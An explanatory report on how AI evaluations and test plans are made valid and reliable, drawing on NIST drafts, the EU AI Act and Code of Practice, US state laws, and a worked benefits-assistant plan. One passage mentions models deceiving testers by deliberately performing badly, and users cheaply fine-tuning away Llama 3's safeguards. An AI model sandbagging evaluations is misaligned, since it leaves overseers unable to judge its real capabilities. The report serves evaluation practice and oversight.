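# Validity and reliability of evaluations in AI risk-management test plans

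## What do validity, reliability and "test plan" mean for an AI system?

People apply the standards of validity and reliability both to AI systems and to the tests of those systems. In risk management, an AI system counts as valid if it suits its owner's intended use, and as reliable if it keeps working without failure. A test counts as valid if its scores mean what the evaluator takes them to mean, and as reliable if repeating the measurement gives much the same score.

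An evaluation is a documented procedure for determining how far an AI model or system meets stated criteria. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus the instructions, databases, other software and people around it. A test plan is a document, fixed before testing starts, that states what the evaluator will measure, which cases they will use, how they will score the outputs, and which decision each result will lead to.

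### One question, from prompt to score

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a language model can work out how late a payment is. One test question is how many days late a payment was if it was due on 3 March and arrived on 17 April. The answer is 45. The question and its answer make up one test item, which some evaluators call a task, a sample or an example.

A harness is the software that presents items to the model, gives it any tools it may use and records its responses. The harness combines the question with other text, such as an instruction to reply with a number only, to form the prompt. It also passes on settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does on a problem before it answers. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation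 and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, sorts such choices into task settings (how the model receives an item and what it may do to solve it), inference settings (how it generates its output) and scoring settings. Even when all of these are fixed and the temperature is zero, outputs can vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Evaluators therefore often give the model the same item several times, and each attempt is called a trial.

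Suppose the model replies, "The payment was 45 days late," and a grader must decide whether that is correct. A program that accepts only the characters 45 rejects the reply, while a program that looks for the number inside the sentence accepts it. A person would presumably accept it too, as would a second language model working from written criteria (known as LLM-as-a-judge). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the trade-offs in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a right answer that takes an unexpected form. A model can handle free text, but its verdicts vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human ones. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

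If the lender were testing an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, it would also have to choose what to grade. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a trial, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, a booking agent's transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

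A metric then turns outputs into a number. In *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) loosely defined a metric as a function from a system's possible outputs to numbers or categories, and a measurement as applying one metric to one system by one described method. The simplest metric for the lender gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then averages the scores. If the model gets 170 of 200 items right, the reported score is 85%.

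That figure depends on the harness (the software through which a model acts as an agent), settings and grader as well as the model, so it can change a lot while the model stays the same. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, and using a better harness is not quite the same as correcting an error. Either way, a reader who saw only the 42% would have badly underestimated the model.

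The International Network uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of operating procedures, covering which items to use, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. A test plan includes the protocol, the reason for testing and the decision that depends on the result. Evaluators have to write the plan before testing, because someone who picks the grader or the pass mark after reading the answers has a good chance of finding some combination that the system passes. The International Network recommends the same practice, which it calls preregistration, in which evaluators write down, review and approve their experiments before they test the model.

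NIST has published such a plan for ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The plan distinguishes three kinds of testing. Model testing confirms the capabilities claimed for a model, red teaming looks for possible adverse outcomes, and field testing examines effects on people under regular use. The plan also provides for "redlines", definitions that separate safe from unsafe behaviour, so that assessors do not have to decide where the boundary lies while assessing outputs.

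### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST groups the ways of checking an AI system under the abbreviation TEVV, which stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. People use these four words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. NIST tries to distinguish them in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future international standard.

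Evaluation is the outline's general term for using a clear and documented method to determine whether, or how far, a target meets a set of criteria. Comparing software vendors can be evaluation, and so can interviewing users. Testing is one strict method of evaluation, in which the evaluator determines one or more measurable characteristics by a specified and repeatable procedure. Counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset produce the right response is testing, but an open-ended interview normally is not.

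Verification and validation are evaluations that check whether a system meets certain requirements. NIST draws on ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for both terms. Verification checks a system against its specification. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, reproduces the ISO definition in its entry *verification* (2015): "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The current entry keeps this wording. Validation checks a system against the requirements of its intended use. As NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes the definition from ISO 9000:2015, the evidence must show that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled".

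The lender's system can pass verification and still fail validation. If the specification calls for a count of calendar days and the system counts them without a mistake, it passes verification. But if the lender's contracts charge interest by the working day, the system produces wrong bills and fails validation. Anyone who has the specification can verify the system, but validating it requires knowing how it will be used, and in AI someone else often has that knowledge. NIST points out that a developer knows the model well but is unlikely to know what resellers and end users will do with it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight.

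These definitions are provisional. NIST calls them its "current understanding" and invited comments on them until September 2025. At the end of July 2026, NIST's project page still listed the TEVV document as a draft outline, though a companion document on AI documentation had already reached a full public draft. In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards and guidelines, describes the next step as turning the outlines and feedback into concrete text. A US committee would then submit that text to the international bodies, which may change it again. Other usages also persist. The International Network, for example, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks presented to a model, which is closer to what NIST means by a test.

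### Two subjects that share the same words

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and treats it as the base for the rest, such as safety and fairness. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and NIST is now revising it. "Valid" and "reliable" both describe the system. Validity means fitness for the intended use, as in the ISO definition of validation. Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. This definition, which is not specific to AI, comes from a separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022.

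Psychologists and educational researchers also describe tests as valid or reliable. They use tests to measure constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, which they can't observe directly and so infer from performance on test items. A test is valid if its scores support that inference, and reliable if its scores change little when the test is repeated.

NIST's own work applies validity and reliability to both tests and AI systems. Among the terms that the 2025 outline is to define, NIST lists "validity (of a TEVV approach)" and "reliability (of a TEVV approach)", which are properties of the test. The announcement of NIST's 2026 draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also concerns the validity of evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to that draft with findings on the reliability of AI agents,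 which is a property of the system. Both usages are acceptable, but readers have to check each time whether the term describes the test or the system.

An unreliable system can be measured very reliably. Suppose the lender's model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. It would be too unreliable to use, since half the bills would be wrong. But an evaluator who runs 10,000 independent trials will get a score between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

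If both dates in every test item fall in the same month, a crude program that subtracts the first day number from the second scores 100% every time. Given 3 March and 17 April, the same program wrongly returns 14. The test is perfectly repeatable, but it measures only the ability to subtract, not the ability to count days late, and running it again would not reveal the problem. NIST gives a more realistic case, in which an organisation sets out to test the security of an AI system but examines only the model. Its findings may be correct, but they would not cover the infrastructure, which is part of the system and open to attack.

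Reliability and validity can also conflict. The outline gives the example of user satisfaction, which is a broad and rather vague concept. An evaluator can leave it abstract and survey users, or break it down into narrow metrics that a program can compute. NIST observes that the narrower concept may give more reliable results but be less valid, because it captures less of what the evaluator wanted to know. An evaluator can give up only so much reliability for validity, though, because a score that varies widely between runs cannot support much of a conclusion.

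Four more terms divide up the ways in which a test can deserve trust, or fail to.

- **Construct validity** is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. The same-month test lacks it. How an evaluator gathers such evidence is a subject of its own.
- **Internal validity** is freedom from errors of method within the test setting. A grader that rejects "45 days" because it expects "45" damages it, however well the lender chose the questions.
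- **External validity** is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. Real customers may write dates in two formats, or leave out the year, where the test items were tidy.
- **Reproducibility** is the ability of other people to obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. It depends on records, and the International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings.

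The last three often appear together. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats them as the aims of good practice for general-purpose AI, and the International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice, drawn up by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires developers to demonstrate all three. Definitions of external validity also vary. NIST's risk framework describes it as generalising beyond training conditions, whereas the International Network means generalising from test conditions to real ones. A test made of new but artificial questions could therefore have external validity in NIST's sense but not in the Network's.

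### Why the test matters to the claim about the system

The words "objective evidence" in ISO's definition of validation link the two subjects. An organisation cannot confirm that a language model is fit for use just by inspecting it. NIST notes that formal verification of large models, a mathematical proof that they meet a specification, is generally not feasible, and that evaluation results often show tendencies or likelihoods. So the evidence for a claim such as "this system calculates lateness correctly" is largely a set of scores, and the claim can be no better than the test that produced them. This is presumably why NIST, in discussing the accuracy of systems, also says that accuracy measurements should always come with clearly defined test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and with details of the method.

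A bad test leaves the claim about a system unsupported, and it can make the system look better or worse than it is. The lender with the same-month test would deploy a useless program because it scored perfectly. An organisation that had relied on the first CORE-Bench result would have rejected a model that completed nearly all of the tasks with corrected grading and a better harness.

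## What do risk frameworks require evaluations to show?

Several laws, voluntary guides and standards now call for evaluations of AI, as does a pledge that companies signed with the US president. They call for evidence about AI systems or the companies that build them, but only a few also address the quality of the tests behind that evidence. The two that address it in the most detail, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, are both voluntary.

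### NIST's framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size and in any sector. It is voluntary, but a customer can write it into a contract. NIST divides risk management into four functions, called Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the context and its risks), Measure (assessing those risks) and Manage (responding to them). It lists numbered outcomes under each function, and describes them as neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence of steps. Most outcomes that concern testing are under Measure.

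Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. Without that record, a reader of the results could not tell a risk that turned out to be small from one that nobody examined. In the *Measure* chapter of the framework's playbook, a companion list of suggested actions, NIST also advises organisations to define acceptable limits for performance and to record the metrics they considered but did not use. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessment by independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both, so a company can satisfy it with its own staff.

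Three outcomes set out the evidence that an organisation should have about the system:

- **MEASURE 2.1:** documentation of the test sets, the metrics and the tools used in testing.
- **MEASURE 2.3:** performance measured, in numbers or in words, and demonstrated "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".
- **MEASURE 2.5:** a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, with documented limits on how far this holds beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed.

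If the lender from the previous section had tested only dates written with the day before the month, it would have to record that the result may not hold for American customers.

NIST does not define how much evidence counts as a demonstration. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance (the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear), and it leaves "precise threshold values" to human judgement. Where no regulator or industry body has set a limit, the organisation sets its own and tests itself against it.

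Other outcomes concern the test itself. Under MAP 2.3, an organisation identifies and documents questions of experimental design, data representativeness and construct validation. Under MEASURE 2.13, it evaluates whether its metrics and testing processes are effective. MEASURE 4 adds outside feedback, including advice from domain experts and users, and data from the field. These steps would probably expose the flaw in the same-month test, which a program could pass by subtracting one day number from another. A billing clerk would notice the missing cases, or customers with wrong bills would complain.

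In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST describes the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" as a problem for the whole field, and warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements. NIST had no evidence at the time that the framework makes AI more trustworthy, and left that evaluation for later.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists suggested actions for systems that produce text, images or other content. One action, which the website myctrl.tools reproduces under MEASURE 2.5, is to avoid extrapolating a system's performance or capabilities from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. For instance, a high mark in a multiple-choice law exam would not be enough to show that a system gives sound legal advice. Under MEASURE 2.13, NIST suggests building a measurement error model for each metric before deployment, to demonstrate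 construct validity. Such a model describes how far, and in which direction, the scores are likely to differ from the quantity the evaluator cares about. This is demanding, and few of the other instruments include anything similar. The profile also recommends evaluation in real-world scenarios, because problems may go unnoticed in a controlled test.

The 2023 text remains current while NIST revises it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The testing outcomes described above do not mention these subjects, so the instruction alone gives no reason to expect those outcomes to change. Other parts seem more likely to change, such as MAP 1.2, which calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. NIST is also developing material to accompany the framework. Its web page *AI Risk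 Management Framework* lists an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and separate drafts (AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, and TEVV-Athlon) cover procedure.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and it sets separate testing duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

With some exceptions, a system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or judging people's creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The lender's day counter probably would not be high-risk, but a system that used late payments to score loan applicants probably would be.

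Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to test it before putting it on the market. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and they must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may go wrong, for example no more than two wrong answers in a hundred. Because the metrics and thresholds must be defined in advance, part of preregistration becomes a legal duty. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

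Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level. It relies on harmonised European standards for much of the detail, and a provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

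These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

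In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) noted that evaluation results under the EU AI Act could plausibly lead the AI Office to demand information or safety measures, have a model removed from the market or, in extreme cases, fine the provider. They also found that no standards yet existed for the quality of such evaluations, even though the Act required standardised protocols.

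### The Code of Practice

The 2025 Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and providers may demonstrate compliance with Article 55 by other means. The AI Office can use the code to assess signatories' compliance, though adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

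Appendix 3 of the chapter requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the glossary gives examples of how to demonstrate each.

The examples given are not compulsory. For internal validity, they include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects an effect that exists), keeping test data out of training, repeated runs under varied conditions, and close inspection of outputs. For external validity, a signatory can document the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from the real world. To support reproducibility, a signatory can have an independent party successfully repeat the evaluation, or securely release the data, code and methods to the AI Office.

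The definitions very probably come from the RAND paper. Paskov and colleagues wrote it for the code's drafters, among others, and proposed the same three criteria plus a fourth. They described internally valid results as "not due to methodological shortcomings", and the code uses "free from methodological shortcomings". In both texts, an externally valid result can serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour outside the evaluation environment. Both also recommend "controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation". A confounding variable is something other than the capability under test that could explain the score. The glossary does not name the paper, so the borrowing is an inference from the wording, which overlaps too much to be easily explained by chance.

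The code differs from the paper by Paskov and colleagues in three ways. The paper treated validity as a matter of degree, whereas the code requires signatories to ensure it. The paper also accepted that reproducibility may not suit every kind of evaluation, provided that evaluators justify its absence, but the code's general requirement has no such exception. Finally, the code omits the paper's fourth criterion, portability, which meant that different organisations could run the same evaluation on their own equipment with little extra work. This would have helped outsiders check a developer's results.

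The term "construct validity" also disappeared. Paskov and colleagues placed it within external validity, but the code's definition of external validity does not mention it. The drafters may have thought the general wording covered it. Still, a signatory that reads only the glossary will find much more about sample sizes and repeated runs than about whether the questions measure the capability. NIST's voluntary framework is more explicit on this point.

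The code has a separate clause on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings under which a model shows what it can do. Signatories must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the malicious users they are worried about, and the tools and software they expect people to use with the model.

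Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's tests of whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content. The tests did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they could do cheaply by training the model further. The results could therefore be accurate for the model as Meta released it but provide little evidence of what a determined user could do with it.

Appendix 3 also says that evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Indications of this include a doctorate, three years of relevant work, or having designed a published and widely used evaluation method. Teams need enough access to the model, enough computing power, and engineers who can find software bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. They also need enough time. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods,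 but this is a guide, and a new or difficult method may take longer.

Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators as well, meaning people with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. There are two exceptions:

- **No qualified evaluator.** A signatory may go ahead if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone suitable. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
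- **A similarly safe or safer model.** No external evaluation is necessary if the model scores no higher than an already accepted model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, has no known differences that would materially increase the risk, and raises no materially different risk scenario.

The second exception is practical, since a company should not have to repeat an expensive assessment for every small update. But it also means that a lightweight benchmark can help excuse a developer from a thorough assessment, so a benchmark that misses a new capability does more damage here than a wrong score usually would.

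Before release, signatories report to the AI Office on how they conducted and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities, along with all results relevant to understanding the risks. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a flaw that affects a whole test, but they are too few to establish an error rate. In the same-month test, for example, all five items would have both dates in one month, which an attentive reader might notice. If a flaw affected only one item in ten, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office would need more samples to detect flaws of that size reliably, and it can ask for them.

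Test quality also affects the decision to release a model. Signatories to the code define measurable risk tiers based largely on capabilities, and must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company with weaker tests should therefore leave a wider margin, though the code gives no formula for how much wider.

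### ISO standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. It is voluntary and open to organisations of any kind, and an independent body can certify that an organisation conforms to it. The standard requires an organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, and to choose methods that give valid results. A control in its annex calls for the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures, and to set criteria for their use. A certificate shows that an organisation has a working management system, but not that any particular AI system has passed a test or that the test was good.

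The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals specifically with testing AI systems. Part 2, an overview, appeared in 2025 and applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. It is a technical specification, a format ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. Other parts were in preparation in 2025, including ones on verification and validation analysis and on red teaming. The series helps testers organise their work, but they must choose the pass mark themselves.

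### State laws, the White House Accord and "super intelligence"

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 55, but three states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they conclude from a test, but it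 sets no standard for the test's validity.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How informative these audits are will depend on the criteria the auditors apply.

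The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Two days later, *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* (Ruiz) reported it as a safety pledge by chief executives. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies choose their auditors up to a month before they know the standards. None of these steps specifies what a model evaluation has to show.

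The accord's title uses the US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence", which an executive order told federal agencies to adopt on the day of the accord. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the name was already a term of art. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses human abilities, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the official usage more aspirational than accurate. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*), so an "SI system" in a new federal document can be an ordinary chatbot.

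Agencies have moved quickly. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA is changing its communications and digital systems. At NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Its remit does not include licensing models.

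The change from "AI" to "SI" is incomplete, so anyone looking for American guidance has to search for both terms. NIST retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but at the end of September 2026 the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Newer drafts use "SI", including SP 2400-102, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that NIST (2026) released in November, and SP 2400-801, on evaluating how much AI helps people carry out a task. NIST is taking comments on SP 2400-801 until 22 February 2027.

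### What the rules leave open

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary; under revision | Documented tests in conditions like those of use, known limits, and a check on the measurement itself |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance; declared accuracy |
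| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding since August 2025 | Evaluation by standardised, state-of-the-art protocols; adversarial testing |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Providers of such models who sign | Voluntary; one way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 | Internal and external validity, reproducibility, strong elicitation, qualified teams, external evaluators |
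| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary; certification available | Measurement methods that give valid results; documented verification and validation |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | People who test AI | Voluntary; partly published by 2025 | Guidance on the testing process |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Binding since January 2026 | Published thresholds; summaries of risk assessments and results |
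| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Binding from January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | In effect from 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; minimum control standards due in January 2027 |

None of these instruments prescribes a method for a given risk. The Code of Practice lists question-and-answer sets, red teaming, simulations and several other methods, and lets signatories choose whichever is appropriate. Organisations also mostly choose their own thresholds, even under Article 9, which fixes only when the provider must do so. And none of the instruments specifies how much evidence is enough. For example, a provider could meet a 95% threshold with 19 correct answers out of 20 or with 1,900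 out of 2,000. The second result provides much more evidence, but Article 9 does not distinguish between them.

Industry critics nonetheless consider the European rules too prescriptive. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go beyond Article 55 of the Act, which does not mention 20 business days, five random samples or compulsory external evaluators, although a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) refers to independent external testing "as appropriate". The US government has a similar concern, since one of CAISI's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Paskov and colleagues raised a different concern, that fixed standards could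 hold back a young field. They also warned that benchmarks lose value as their questions leak into training data, which means that a law naming a particular benchmark might soon require a useless test.

The opposite objection is that the rules are too vague to enforce. The code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art". Its glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology beyond that. To show that a test fell short, a regulator must first establish where that forefront was at the time, and many of the people who know work for the companies being assessed. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is also partly about vagueness, because a developer cannot be sure that it has done enough.

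Both objections have some force, since the code sets detailed procedures but only loose requirements for evidence. The loose requirements are the bigger problem for a test's validity. A well-qualified team could spend 20 business days running the same-month test, with an outside evaluator present, and the score would still not show that the system can count days late. The code's fixed numbers make such a failure easier to notice, but somebody still has to judge whether the questions fit the claim.

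Article 9 suggests a partial solution. If providers must commit to a metric and a threshold before testing, the law can let people who know the system choose both, while preventing them from changing the threshold after they see the score. They could still choose an easy test in advance.

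## How is a requirement turned into a test plan?

Laws and risk frameworks mostly leave organisations to choose their own tests. Since 2025, several bodies have published guidance on how to choose and run them. All of it is voluntary, and NIST's contributions are still drafts. The publishers agree that an evaluator should first settle what the result is for, then define what to measure, and only then choose the questions.

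### Guidance on procedure

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of items that software presents and grades. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently assess AI. NIST appears not to have published a final version, and the International Network's guide of July 2026 still cites the draft.

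The first of the NIST draft's three parts covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should record how they will use the result, which capability they want to measure, and whether a benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. For example, a written exam in benefits law would be a proxy for the ability to advise people who claim benefits.

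The second part covers running the test. The evaluator designs a protocol that allows fair comparison between models, resembles real use and controls costs. NIST treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. In the third part, on analysis and reporting, NIST advises evaluators to state the uncertainty of a score and to claim no more than the test supports. Smith adds that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people working with the system.

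The International Network based its guide on AI 800-2 and wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It gives only high-level steps for defining objectives and refers readers to AI 800-2 for detail. Evaluators should define the construct precisely, list what they exclude, and measure its components separately if it has several. They should also justify any use of automated grading, since the wish to automate can push them towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The guide does not cover how to write new tests or interpret results, so an organisation with its own questions and pass mark needs further help.

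RAND organised its 2025 suggestions into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Unlike the Network, RAND includes uplift studies, which are experiments that compare what people achieve with and without an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from November, is also about these studies.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a broader draft, AI 200-2, in August. The draft describes a method for designing an assessment of any AI system, from a statistical model to an agent, around an organisation's own goals. The assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, uses a set of "Events" and "Tools" to collect data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For example, an agency might use two Events, a question test to collect data on correctness and a trial with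 members of the public to collect data on comprehension.

Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages of the method:

1. **Articulate and organise:** the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. **Define and construct:** it decides what to measure and how.
3. **Apply and measure:** it runs the tests.
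4. **Synthesise and interrogate:** it interprets the results for the people who have to make a decision.

An organisation could use NIST's draft AI 200-2 to work out which tests it needs, and NIST's draft AI 800-2 to run any of those tests that are automated benchmarks. NIST took comments on AI 200-2 until 6 October 2026.

### The military precedent

US military programmes have long had to produce plans of this kind. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a report on the US Air Force, describes the "test and evaluation master plan". The office in charge of a programme writes this plan, which sets out thresholds and objectives, evaluation criteria, and decision points.

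The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification and the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. The two phases roughly correspond to verification and validation. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, so everyone knows in advance what happens after a failure.

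The National Academies concluded that this process had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for AI. A deployed model will encounter conditions absent from its training data, and its developers have to keep retraining it, so testing can't end with a single approval. In 2023 the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. "We are not classically trained to do this," one speaker told the committee. A civilian organisation can copy the fixed thresholds and decision points, but its plan also needs to specify which changes to the system require a new test.

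### A plan for a benefits assistant

Suppose a public agency has an AI assistant that answers claimants' questions about which benefits they are entitled to. The agency requires at least 90% of the answers to be correct. It tests the assistant on 400 questions, five about each of 80 case files, and a grader marks 368 answers (92%) correct.

The agency should write its plan before anyone knows that figure. The table gives one possible version. Apart from the 90% requirement and the test size, its numbers are choices the agency might make, and no standard prescribes them.

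| Field | What the agency writes | Threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and decision | Wrong advice could cost claimants money they are owed. The head of the advice service will decide whether the assistant may answer without a caseworker checking | Use of the score for a decision that the test does not fit |
| Claim | The assistant answers at least 90% of the questions in the stated population correctly | Conclusions broader than the evidence |
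| Construct | Determining entitlement from a case file and the current rules. Excluded: payment amounts, tone, whether claimants understand the answer, and deliberate attempts to mislead the assistant | Measuring a different ability, such as fluent writing |
| Population | Entitlement questions that claimants asked advisers in the past 12 months, from files with at least five questions | Artificial questions, tidier than real ones |
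| Sample | 80 files at random, then five random questions from each | A selection of easy cases |
| Metric and threshold | Percentage of correct answers, with 90% required. A partly correct answer counts as wrong | A change of metric or pass mark to suit the score |
| Grader | A language model compares each answer with a key that two benefits specialists wrote independently. Specialists regrade 100 random answers without seeing its verdicts, and all 400 if they disagree with it on more than five | Grading errors |
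| Version and settings | Exact model, instructions, rules database, temperature, reasoning effort and web access, all the same as in the planned service | A test of a different system from the one claimants will use |
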